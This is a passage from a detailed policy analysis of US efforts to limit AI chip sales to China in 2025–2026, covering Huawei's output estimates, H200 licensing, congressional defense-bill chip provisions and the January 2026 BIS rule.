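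The newest independent estimate comes from Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of research by the group Epoch AI. They expect Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, has half the computing power of Nvidia's H100 and a seventh that of Nvidia's B300. Combining the gaps in chip production and computing power per chip, they conclude that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. They also expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030.

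| Who estimated | Year covered | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | 2025 | 200,000 from Huawei |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 200,000 to 300,000 from Huawei |
| IDC | 2025 | 812,000 from Huawei, including weaker models |
| US officials, December 2025 | 2026 | "A few million" 910Cs |
| DIGITIMES | 2026 | 2.12 million high-end chips from all Chinese vendors, over half from Huawei |
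| Somala and Bye | 2026 | 1.5 million from Huawei |

Going by these figures, the officials who advised Trump overestimated Huawei. They expected it to make a few million 910Cs, but it seems likely to make about half as many chips, with a weaker one as its flagship. Moolenaar was right about total computing power but underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. In July he relied on the estimate of 200,000, which now looks far too low for 2025.

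Some of the chips in the 2026 estimate may also have come from abroad. Moolenaar had assumed that Huawei would have to depend on Chinese factories from then on. But McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says the US government did not fully enforce its rules against Chinese shell companies using TSMC and Samsung until BIS reimposed them in November 2026. Other Chinese designers openly relied on foreign factories for less powerful chips. The Chinese newspaper Economic Observer reported in *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026) that shares in the chip designer Enflame fell 20% and those of its rival MetaX almost 15% when the new rule took effect on November 19.

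Memory is still the hardest part for China to make. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer was producing high-bandwidth memory in volume by late November 2026. Huawei was shipping memory under its own name without saying who made it.

### Where the figure of 900,000 chips comes from

Critics of the H200 approval often said that it let China buy nearly 900,000 chips, about twice what Chinese factories would produce in 2026. Both numbers come from the CNAS analysis by Janet Egan and James Sanders. They first had to estimate American purchases, because BIS's January 2026 rule capped exports of each chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States.

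Nvidia had sold an estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025, and Egan and Sanders judged that two million were H200s. They added AMD's MI325X, the other chip they expected the administration to approve, whose sales equaled the computing power of 97,000 H200s. About 85% of the world's AI computing power outside China was in the United States, so they assumed that American customers had bought 85% of these chips. The cap is half of that:

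(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 × 0.50 ≈ 891,000

The estimate of Chinese production in 2026 was the average of two forecasts from the previous year. SemiAnalysis expected 300,000 910Cs, while Bloomberg expected 600,000 plus 100,000 910Ds, a chip that never appeared on Huawei's roadmap. The average was equivalent to 390,000 H200s by TPP, so the cap was 2.3 times that estimate.

The estimate of the cap has held up fairly well. McGuire, in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, assumed slightly higher American purchases and arrived at about a million H200s. The CNAS estimate of Chinese production has not held up. Somala and Bye's figure for Huawei alone is 1.5 million chips, at half an H100 each. That equals the computing power of 750,000 H200s, nearly twice the CNAS figure. By their count, buying up to the cap would still give China about 1.2 times the computing power that Huawei, its largest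 chipmaker, could supply in a year.

Egan and Sanders warned that their production figure was uncertain and could rise if China solved its memory problem.

### What Beijing did with the offers

Beijing has never fully accepted an American offer of AI chips. It had already told companies not to buy the H20, and when Trump approved the H200 in December 2025, Chinese officials held emergency meetings and told the large technology companies to pause their orders, according to Khawam.

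In January 2026, Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country. CNAS reported that officials also advised companies not to buy the chip "unless necessary" and discussed exceptions for universities and research. Because Beijing never published a ban, it could relax or tighten the policy at will. By early March it had given some large companies conditional approval, reportedly on the understanding that they would also buy Chinese chips.

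In July Beijing was preparing to allow limited purchases. The aim, according to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept working toward self-sufficiency. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that the first sizable deliveries came that summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. American licenses were understood to allow each company up to 100,000, but James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, says each had to keep most of those chips outside mainland China.

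Those 20,000 chips are about 3% of the nearly 580,000 that Commerce had licensed by November. Their combined computing power is less than 3% of what Somala and Bye expect from Huawei in 2026.

### A bargaining tactic or a settled policy

McGuire thinks Beijing refused the H20 as a bargaining tactic, because Chinese labs were so short of computing power that any American chip would have helped them. There is good evidence of the shortage. Khawam reports that Alibaba's top AI scientist gave China at most a 20% chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years, mainly for lack of computing power. The timing also fits, since Beijing rejected the H20 in August and Washington offered a much stronger chip in December. But no official is known to have said that the refusal influenced Trump, and Bloomberg reported a different reason for the offer.

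A negotiating tactic is a weaker explanation for how Beijing treated the H200. If Beijing had only been holding out for a better chip, it could have accepted the H200 in large numbers, though it may have been waiting for Blackwell. American license terms also kept the numbers low by delaying shipments. But Beijing made companies buy Chinese chips as a condition of importing American ones, which it is unlikely to have done if it expected them to depend on Nvidia for years.

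Wei Shaojun of China's semiconductor industry association said of the policy in January 2026, "The purpose of importing is to catch up better." AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis likewise thought China was trying to become self-sufficient while getting the best chips it could in the meantime. After a year of H200 policy, this looks like the best explanation of Beijing's behavior. Beijing still bargains over individual chips, but it seems to have decided to eventually replace them with Chinese ones.

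The two readings have different consequences for the arguments in Washington:

| | If Beijing was bargaining | If Beijing has settled on Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| For the hawks | The chips are valuable to China, and giving way invites a demand for Blackwell | Few H200s arrive, so the harm is far smaller than the cap suggests |
| For the White House | The chips are worth something in negotiations, but China will buy them only until it can do without | Sales cannot take the market from Huawei, because Beijing reserves it |

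David Sacks hoped that H200 sales would take customers from Huawei and keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software. Limited imports for training fall short of that hope, because they help Chinese labs with the work Huawei's chips do worst and leave Huawei most of its customers for everything else. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, as ServerNews reported in *Глава Huawei* (2026). He relied on Huawei's own data and conceded that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. IDC estimated that Nvidia still led the market in 2025, with a 55% share.

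### What Huawei gains when Washington refuses a sale

Refusing a sale gives Huawei extra business only if Huawei has spare chips to sell. Moolenaar cited a report from November 2025 that Beijing was rationing SMIC's capacity to put Huawei's orders first. Ten months later, Huawei admitted that it still could not meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). While the shortage lasts, a Chinese lab that can't buy 10,000 H200s mostly goes without, and Huawei makes no more chips that year than it would have anyway.

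Over several years, Huawei does gain the revenue and software developers that Sacks wanted to deny it. Huawei also said in September that it would release the training version of the Ascend 960 three quarters earlier than planned. The 960 is the first Huawei chip that McGuire expected to beat the H200, so if Huawei keeps to the new date, withholding the H200 will matter less from 2027. But selling H200s would prevent these gains only if Beijing let companies buy so many that Huawei was left with unsold chips, and Beijing has not come close to allowing that.

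The evidence so far suggests that refusing to sell China the H200 would hold it back in the short run and add little to what Beijing is already doing to build up Huawei. This could change if Chinese factories solved their memory problem. Huawei might then have chips to spare, and each refused H200 sale could go to Huawei instead.

Engineers could test part of this by taking apart Ascend 950s built in 2026 to see who made the processors and the memory. Commerce could also compare its December 2025 forecast of Huawei's output with what Huawei has made, and give Congress the analysis that Moolenaar requested. BIS knows which H200 licenses Nvidia has not used. To learn more about Beijing's intentions, it could ask Nvidia for each one whether the customer failed to get permission from China, refused the American terms or chose a Huawei chip.

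## Why the defense bill lost its chip provision in 2025 and what changed in 2026

Legislators tried twice to limit chip sales to China through the annual defense bill. The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in the bill it passed in October 2025, but negotiators left the act out of the final text two months later. In 2026 three other chip measures had a weaker start because the Senate could not agree to debate its defense bill. Yet by early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three in the final version. The second attempt had more powerful sponsors and required less of Trump, and it reached the final negotiations when Nvidia was in serious political trouble.

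### How GAIN got into the Senate's bill

Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025 and managed the defense bill on the floor. In September he put GAIN into his manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's manager offers together, usually after leaders of both parties have cleared them. Akin found the text on page 80. The bill had stalled by then, and Mintz (2025) reported that senators were considering only 17 amendments under a deal to get it moving. GAIN did not need one of those places because it was already in Wicker's package.

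The House had passed its own defense bill on September 10, by 231 votes to 196. Moolenaar had drafted a version of GAIN for it, but the bill passed without any chip provision, so House negotiators would have none to defend.

On October 9 the Senate passed its bill 77 to 20. Banks has since said that GAIN "passed the Senate," which is true, but senators did not hold a recorded vote on GAIN itself. Washington Technology described the manager's package as a set of "noncontroversial" amendments. LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service, shows that senators approved other amendments that day by voice vote, which does not record how each senator voted.

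The 77 senators who backed the earlier version, which included GAIN, were voting on a year's policy for the entire military. A senator who disliked GAIN was unlikely to oppose the whole bill over one provision, and some who voted no may have supported GAIN but objected to something else. On December 17, the Senate passed the final bill, without GAIN, by the same vote of 77 to 20.

Republican senators kept GAIN in the defense bill in the October vote, even though David Sacks had spent September urging them to drop it. This suggests that few of them objected to it strongly, but it doesn't show how many would have defied Trump in a separate vote.

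### How it came out again

After the Senate passed GAIN, its opponents had to stop it in negotiations with the House. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the White House Office of Legislative Affairs joined Sacks's campaign against the measure shortly before Thanksgiving. Officials called key lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, and told them to oppose it. Axios cited four unnamed sources for this account and judged that GAIN's chances were now "slim to none."

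Scalise had a large say in which Senate provisions House Republicans would accept, so he was a sensible person to call. The sponsors had already rewritten GAIN in ways that pleased Amazon and Microsoft, but they had not satisfied the White House.

On December 3, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept GAIN out of the defense bill. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) cited two sources who did not expect it in the final text. Jensen Huang was in Washington on December 3, meeting Trump and members of Congress.

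Some later accounts overstate how decisive that day was. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*, citing Bloomberg, said that the House "rejected" the measure on Wednesday after Huang's meetings. Bloomberg's opening paragraphs say lawmakers left the provision out of a negotiated text, which does not require a House vote. Bloomberg also published the news at 12:50 p.m. Washington time, and Axios had given GAIN little chance before Thanksgiving. Huang's meetings may have helped settle the decision to drop the provision, but the move to drop it probably began earlier.

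### What is known about the lobbying

Sacks and Nvidia both openly opposed GAIN. The evidence for the calls to Scalise comes from anonymous sources, but there were four sources, and their account fits what happened next.

When Banks questioned Huang at a Senate hearing a year later, he said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired "dozens of lobbyists" to fight the bill and press him to abandon it, according to Faisal. It would be hard for an outsider to check how much Nvidia spent on GAIN, because companies have to disclose their total federal lobbying spending and the issues they lobby on, but not how much they spend on each bill.

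It is harder still to know whether Nvidia's lobbying changed the result. Lawfare wrote that negotiators dropped GAIN "after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia," but that establishes only the order of events, not whose efforts mattered. According to Axios, Huang had persuaded senior officials that an American company should serve the Chinese market. But his influence had limits. His request that Trump discuss AI chip sales with Xi Jinping that autumn set off a fight inside the administration and failed.

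The White House also had its own reason to oppose GAIN, which could have blocked the H200 sales that Trump approved five days after Bloomberg's report. The administration would probably have fought the provision even if Nvidia had not objected.

### The China limits that did pass

Negotiators were willing to restrict business with China in other ways. The defense bill that Trump signed on December 18, 2025, included the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which lets the Treasury Department ban certain American investments in companies from China and other countries of concern, or require investors to report them. It covers companies working on technologies such as advanced chips, AI and quantum computing. The act built on a program that Joe Biden had begun by executive order.

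The law covers investment but not the sale of goods. Treasury could stop an American fund from financing a Chinese chip designer, but Nvidia could still apply to sell H200s to that designer's customers.

The defense law also included many AI provisions, but none of them blocked a chip sale that the president wanted to allow. LawAI, a legal research institute, points to a new steering committee of senior Pentagon officials on advanced AI and a standard way to assess the AI models that the military uses.

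China hawks began looking for another bill almost at once. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a reprint of Bloomberg's story, reported that they planned to pursue stricter limits through the SAFE Chips Act, which would have banned the stronger chips outright. Different measures reached the next defense bill.

### Three measures for the next defense bill

In July 2026 Wicker's committee was preparing another manager's amendment, for the fiscal 2027 bill. It would contain the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to a Punchbowl News item that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted as *Tech* (2026). Banks and Warren had led the push for the three bills in the Senate, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three with bipartisan support.

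AI OVERWATCH and the Chip Security Act cover chips, while the MATCH Act covers the machines that make them. Chinese manufacturers such as SMIC depend on foreign equipment, above all lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and tools from Japan's Tokyo Electron. The United States can easily control what its own toolmakers sell, but a Chinese factory may be able to buy from a Dutch or Japanese company instead. The MATCH Act would press allied governments to restrict the same equipment. It would also restrict servicing, which can affect tools China already owns because they need regular maintenance and spare parts.

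The equipment controls in MATCH are also relevant to Sacks's fear that Huawei would grow if Nvidia left the Chinese market. Huawei can grow only if its suppliers can make enough chips, so someone who shares that fear has a reason to support the controls, whatever they think of selling H200s.

Senator Jim Banks presented his own bill, AI OVERWATCH, as helpful to the president. His office's July 14 announcement described it as putting Trump's existing restrictions on the most advanced chips into law. The bill kept part of GAIN's purpose through a certification on American supply, which also covered the capacity of chip factories abroad, but it left out the right of first refusal and the public notices that chipmakers had attacked.

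### A defense bill in trouble

Banks's office said he had "secured" the measure's place in the Senate defense bill. On the same day, a Senate vote to move toward debating that bill failed 50 to 46 because it needed 60 votes, according to Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Punchbowl attributed the Democrats' opposition to the war with Iran and the bill's cost, not to chips.

Senate leaders withdrew the motion on July 23 (BillTrack50). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the text that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved in June. AI OVERWATCH was therefore in a package that senators had agreed to offer but had not yet voted on, although several news reports described it as part of the Senate's defense bill. GAIN had got further by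 the same point in 2025.

The House also struggled to pass the bill. On June 30 it voted down the rule setting the terms of debate, 198 to 224. A second rule passed three weeks later by three votes, and the bill itself passed on July 22, 216 to 212, a margin of four votes compared with 35 a year earlier. It went to the Senate with an attached Republican elections bill unrelated to defense, the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act.

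A defense bill in this condition could easily have failed, along with its chip measures. But negotiators from the two houses can write a final text even if the Senate hasn't passed its own version, so private agreement among leaders and committee chairs mattered more than usual.

### Nvidia asks the White House for help again

In late August three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Scalise. They wanted the three "urgently needed bills" in the final text. Chalfant (2026), in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, reported that the White House and the technology industry opposed them. In July Punchbowl had noted that the administration had not taken a public position.

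The letter made it somewhat easier for House Republicans to support AI OVERWATCH. In January, influencers had told them that supporting the bill meant siding with Democrats against Trump. That argument was harder to defend when the political arm of the Heritage Foundation also wanted the bill.

A month later, Nvidia and AMD were trying the approach that had worked in 2025. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) cites a September 29 Politico report that both companies had stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials. They wanted the administration to persuade lawmakers to remove or soften the chip provisions, and they argued that broad limits would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Huang was due at the White House that day for a meeting on AI with Trump and Johnson. The week before, he and AMD's chief executive, Lisa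 Su, had attended the state dinner for Xi.

At the end of September, the situation looked much as it had a year earlier. The Senate sponsors had their measures in the manager's amendment, the White House reportedly opposed the measures, and Nvidia was asking the White House to intervene.

Opponents kept fighting the chip measures into November. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, a column on the conservative site Townhall, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt of Kansas called for a defense bill without them (Tiahrt, 2026). Huang had resigned by the time the column appeared.

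### The November scandal

Huang stepped down as chief executive after reports of a romantic relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia's chips. US authorities suspect her of spying for China and suspect Megaspeed of helping Chinese buyers get restricted chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Beijing denies that she is a spy. The relationship does not show that Huang knew of any smuggling or passed on any secrets. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days after he resigned.

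The political effect was immediate. On November 12 Johnson told reporters that he favored limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw a "developing consensus in Congress" for it. A Senate aide told Reuters that Republicans were keen to add such limits to the defense bill. Legislators also criticized Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's oversight of Nvidia's exports, and two people familiar with the discussions said senior White House officials were considering whether to push him out. The Commerce Department, normally one of Nvidia's more useful allies in a fight over export law, was now defending its own record.

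Commerce soon tightened a rule on AI chips, which Dille (2026) called the first policy response to the scandal in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. On November 30, the day before Huang's private testimony to two House committees, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export-control and national security programs (Dille (2026), *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Faisal reports that Nvidia would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its software that can track processors for government audits. In September, industry groups that included Nvidia had told Congress that a similar measure, location checks, would make foreign customers distrust American products.

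### Tim Scott's hearing

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, had the strongest claim to a veto over export provisions in the Senate. On December 3 he signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted by Political Wire. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed.

Shortly afterward he opened a televised hearing with Huang as the witness. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," he said (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He also complained that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He told Huang he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matters before the committee.

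Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were about how Huang had put security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that," rather than about his private life. She accused him of repeatedly lying to justify his sales to China, a charge she had been developing since her letters about smuggling. Huang acknowledged at the hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

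Banks then described Nvidia's campaign against GAIN and asked Huang, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Faisal reports that Huang said he did not recall the comment. Banks evidently thought Huang had come to support limits, but the exchange does not show which measures Huang supported, if any, or whether Nvidia had stopped lobbying in private.

### The terms the negotiators reached

The negotiated terms are known mainly from press reports. The fullest summary is Faisal's, which draws partly on Bloomberg.

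| Measure | What it would do | How the sponsors gave ground |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | The January version had a ban of at least two years |
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | Inventory monitoring may spare companies from tracking every chip |
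| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for allies to align their controls | Companies would need US permission to service restricted tools in China, where an earlier draft banned it |

The sponsors had accepted the 18-month ban by July. The six-month difference between that and a two-year ban matters because Trump leaves office in January 2029. An 18-month ban starting in mid-December 2026 would end in June 2028, leaving Trump about seven months to approve Blackwell sales. A two-year ban starting on the same day would leave him about five weeks. By June 2028, a Blackwell chip from 2025 would also be nearly three years old, whereas the H200 was less than two years old when Trump approved it.

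The H200 itself escapes the ban, so BIS could keep licensing it unless Congress blocked a sale over Trump's likely veto.

AI OVERWATCH now also covers Chinese AI companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers. Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania supported that language. In November, legislators were promoting the Remote Access Security Act for the same purpose. Reuters reported that month that Chinese companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia computing power abroad because they feared the scandal would lead Washington to restrict it.

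ASML, which expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, won a concession on servicing. A license requirement could let it keep servicing its Chinese customers' machines, but only if the administration agreed, so a president who wanted to ease the controls could grant licenses freely. The 150 days for allies are meant to give the Dutch and Japanese governments time to write matching rules. If they did not, the United States would presumably try to enforce its own restrictions on their companies, which could cause a serious dispute.

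Nvidia had much less to lose from the Blackwell ban, since Trump had already refused to let it sell those chips to China. It had also stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China. Less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter, about 2% of its total revenue. The tracking requirements could affect far more of its business, because they would apply to chips going to other countries.

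### Why the second attempt got further

| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | The three measures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading House supporter | Moolenaar, whose committee cannot send bills to the floor | Brian Mast, whose committee approved all three |
| Senate Banking chairman | Not known to have supported it | Endorsed the measures on December 3 |
| Senate floor vote | Passed as part of the defense bill | None by mid-October |
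| White House | Pressed House leaders to remove it | Reportedly opposed in August |
| Nvidia | Lobbied against it | Lobbied against the measures in September, then offered more tracking in November |

Committee approval made a large difference in the House. In 2025 the White House asked Scalise to reject a Senate provision that no House committee had approved. In 2026 he could not easily tell the members of Mast's Foreign Affairs Committee that the subject needed more work, because they had approved AI OVERWATCH almost unanimously.

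The 2026 measures also conflicted less with Trump's plans. GAIN could have blocked H200 sales just as he was about to announce them. AI OVERWATCH would forbid Blackwell sales, which he had already said he would not allow, so Republicans could vote for it and claim to be backing him. They could not have made that claim about Gregory Meeks's bill to ban H200 sales.

These advantages were in place by July, well before the scandal, and they explain why the measures had a better chance than GAIN. They do not explain why the White House failed to get the measures removed in the autumn, when Nvidia and AMD were asking it to. In November 2025, officials had called House leaders to help Nvidia, and few people outside Washington noticed. The same calls in November 2026 would have meant siding with a company whose chief executive had just resigned over a national security scandal. That is probably the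 main reason the last stage went differently. Johnson's remarks and Scott's opening statement support this explanation, but no official is known to have confirmed it.

The scandal's effect is harder to isolate because the midterm elections came within about a week of it. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027. Warren and Meeks, the senior Democrats on the two committees that write export law, would normally become their chairs, and both want stricter limits than these. Scott could help shape the law in December but would lose his chairmanship in January. Opponents of the measures might also have settled for an 18-month Blackwell ban now to avoid a longer one later that included the H200, though this is a guess about their motives.

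Public opinion leaned the same way. In a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute published on December 3, 57% of respondents supported strict limits on selling the most advanced American AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Banks told a defense conference that "over 60 per cent" were against sending China the best chips, but he seems to have been thinking of a broader question, on which 64% said chip trade policy should prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage. Supporters of strict limits still had a comfortable 21-point lead, but there is little sign that opinion changed between the two attempts, so public opinion can't explain much of the difference between them.

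### Where the bill stood in early December

As of December 7, 2026, the chip measures were not yet law because the final text still needed votes in both houses and the president's signature. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include them, Scott had consented, and Bloomberg had reported that the text could come out within days. In remarks his office released on December 6, Banks said the export provisions were "baked into that bill" and urged the Senate to pass it without delay.

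Trump is not known to have said publicly whether he would sign it. The closest thing to a recent statement from his administration came on November 20, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Because he was talking about older chips, his comment is compatible with a ban on Blackwell but harder to reconcile with giving Congress 30 days to block H200 licenses.

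In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution predicted that Trump would have to sign "almost anything" in the defense bill because he wanted more military spending and money for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and legislators got more control over chips. But Huang had already been back for more than a week, and Steinhauser offered no evidence of a trade.

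West's argument is good but not conclusive. The Congressional Research Service lists six fiscal years since the 1970s in which a defense authorization became law after a veto. The most recent veto was Trump's, in December 2020, and Congress overrode it with large majorities in both houses. In the other five cases, Congress passed a revised bill, which sometimes gave the president what he wanted. George W. Bush rejected the fiscal 2008 bill over a provision that exposed Iraq to lawsuits in American courts, and a month later he signed a version that let him waive the provision for Iraq.

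Trump could try the same thing with the chip measures, but he would be short of time. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any unfinished bill lapses then. The next Congress would have to start the defense bill again, with Democrats writing the chip provisions.

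## What Congress changed without passing a law

Congress enacted no limit on AI chip sales to China in 2025, but two of the administration's decisions came close to limits that legislators had pressed for. In January 2026, BIS allowed H200 sales on conditions that resembled those in the GAIN AI Act, and Trump has not let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China. The administration also had its own reasons for these decisions.

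### What the January rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security rule took effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, is well below both limits. Case-by-case review applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. Reviewers still presume denial for chips shipped directly from Taiwan or to a Chinese company's data center in a third country.

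To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify or document that:

1. the sale will not delay any American customer's order for any of the exporter's advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times;
2. making the chips will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or more advanced chips for American users;
3. total exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what American customers have received since it went on sale, measured in TPP;
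4. no military, military-intelligence or weapons user will receive the chips or use them remotely;
5. the buyer screens its own customers and protects the site where it keeps the chips;
6. an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from every shipment.

Because the 50% cap counts all past American sales, it grows only while Americans keep buying the chip. By the end of 2025 they had mostly switched to other chips. The Institute for Progress estimated combined sales of H100s and H200s at 23,000 in the last quarter, and at that pace the cap on H200s would rise by fewer than 12,000 chips a quarter.

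The cap also makes it hard to repeat what Nvidia did with the H20. A new chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its cap, set at half of those sales, would be zero. According to BIS's summary of the rule, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Nvidia therefore could not get the easier review for a Blackwell chip cut down to just under 21,000 TPP for Chinese customers.

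Another condition addresses the risk that the military will use a model a Chinese company trained lawfully. If the buyer runs a cloud service, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not give military users remote access to models trained on the chips. The buyer also needs BIS's agreement to transfer a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to anyone not named in the license. Read literally, this would stop a cloud company from releasing such a model for public download, as DeepSeek does. But the exporter has to rely largely on what the buyer tells it, and the condition doesn't cover buyers that offer no cloud service.

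### How the rule compares with the GAIN AI Act

| Subject | GAIN AI Act | January 2026 rule | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| American orders | No backlog for the same or a comparable chip | No delay to orders for any of the seller's advanced chips | Matches, with wider coverage |
| Production capacity | No foreseeable loss of capacity for US buyers | No diversion of foundry capacity from similar or better chips | Matches, but mentions only foundries |
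| Missing certification | BIS must refuse the license | BIS presumes denial | Weaker |
| Changing the terms | Mostly requires a new law | BIS can act without public comment | Weaker |
| Right of first refusal | US buyers have 15 business days to claim the chips | None | Missing |
| Public notice | Seller announces the planned sale | None | Missing |
| Price and terms | No better deal for foreign buyers | None | Missing |
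| Quantity | No cap | 50% of US sales | Added |
| Chip performance | No binding upper limit | TPP and memory limits | Added |
| Security | Left to BIS's ordinary review | Customer checks and US testing | Added |

The rule's condition on American orders is stricter than GAIN's in one way. Under GAIN, Commerce could have decided that a Blackwell wasn't "comparable" to an H200 and ignored the backlog of Blackwell orders. Under the rule, a delay to any American order for Nvidia's advanced chips counts, whatever the cause. A delay caused by a memory shortage would count, even though the condition on production capacity doesn't mention memory.

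Nvidia reportedly had 3.6 million Blackwells on back order when BIS wrote the rule. To certify that H200 exports would cause no delay, Nvidia would have to either treat long waits as normal or show that the H200s came from stock or spare capacity. GAIN's later versions had the same weakness, because they also allowed for normal lead times.

The missing provisions matter most for checking what the seller says. GAIN would have given American buyers notice of the sale and a chance to claim the chips. Under the rule, Nvidia describes its own order book and BIS decides whether to accept that description. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certification, but a customer whose Blackwell chips arrive late may never learn that H200s went to China in the meantime.

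### Why the conditions resemble GAIN's

Senator Jim Banks, GAIN's lead sponsor, says the administration adopted the bill's core principles. The timing gives his claim some support. Negotiators dropped GAIN in early December, and within six weeks BIS issued a rule with a similar test of American supply. The rule's allowance for normal lead times had also appeared in the sponsors' rewritten bills, but chipmakers had asked for it first, so BIS could have taken it from them.

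The official explanation doesn't mention Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents the rule as following from Trump's December 8 announcement. In it, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, says controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." The rule describes the conditions as a way to keep China's computing capability from exceeding America's and to protect foundry capacity. When officials chose the H200, they had talked about keeping newer chips for American customers, so they may have wanted a supply condition even without prompting from Banks.

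The administration may also have hoped to head off legislation. BIS released the rule on January 13, the day before a House Foreign Affairs hearing on competition with China in AI. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that on the day of the hearing, the White House's top technology adviser separately defended the H200 decision in the administration's first public testimony on the new policy. A week later the committee voted on the AI OVERWATCH Act. A rule that already protected American buyers could have given Republicans a reason to oppose the bill, but only two voted no. The timing is weak evidence of that motive, because BIS needed a rule to carry out Trump's decision and would probably have issued one that winter anyway.

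Congress seems to have taken at least one detail from BIS. The 21,000 TPP limit was in the January rule before it appeared in Brian Mast's June version of AI OVERWATCH, which uses it to define the chips that BIS could not license to China. Mast proposed to write the administration's own limit into law for a time, which helped him argue that the bill supported Trump's policy.

Nvidia also had influence. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, led a $10 million lobbying effort for sales to China and spoke with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day, according to sources cited in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). This lobbying could explain why the rule lacks the public notices and the right of first refusal, which Nvidia's trade association had attacked. It is a poor explanation for the cap and the test of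 American supply, because both could only reduce Nvidia's sales.

All of this evidence is circumstantial. BIS did not cite Congress as a reason in either document, and Banks has an interest in claiming credit for his bill. Pressure from Congress probably helped produce the supply conditions, since the White House had just spent months fighting similar ones. Putting them in a rule gave GAIN's supporters part of what they wanted and left Commerce to judge whether a seller had complied. But officials who had always liked the principle and objected only to being bound by a statute would have done the same. Early drafts of the rule and officials' messages about them could show which explanation is right.

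Congress had much less influence over whether to sell the H200 at all. Trump approved the chip's sale two months after the Senate passed GAIN and four days after two senators introduced a bill to ban such sales.

### Why Nvidia could not sell Blackwell chips to China

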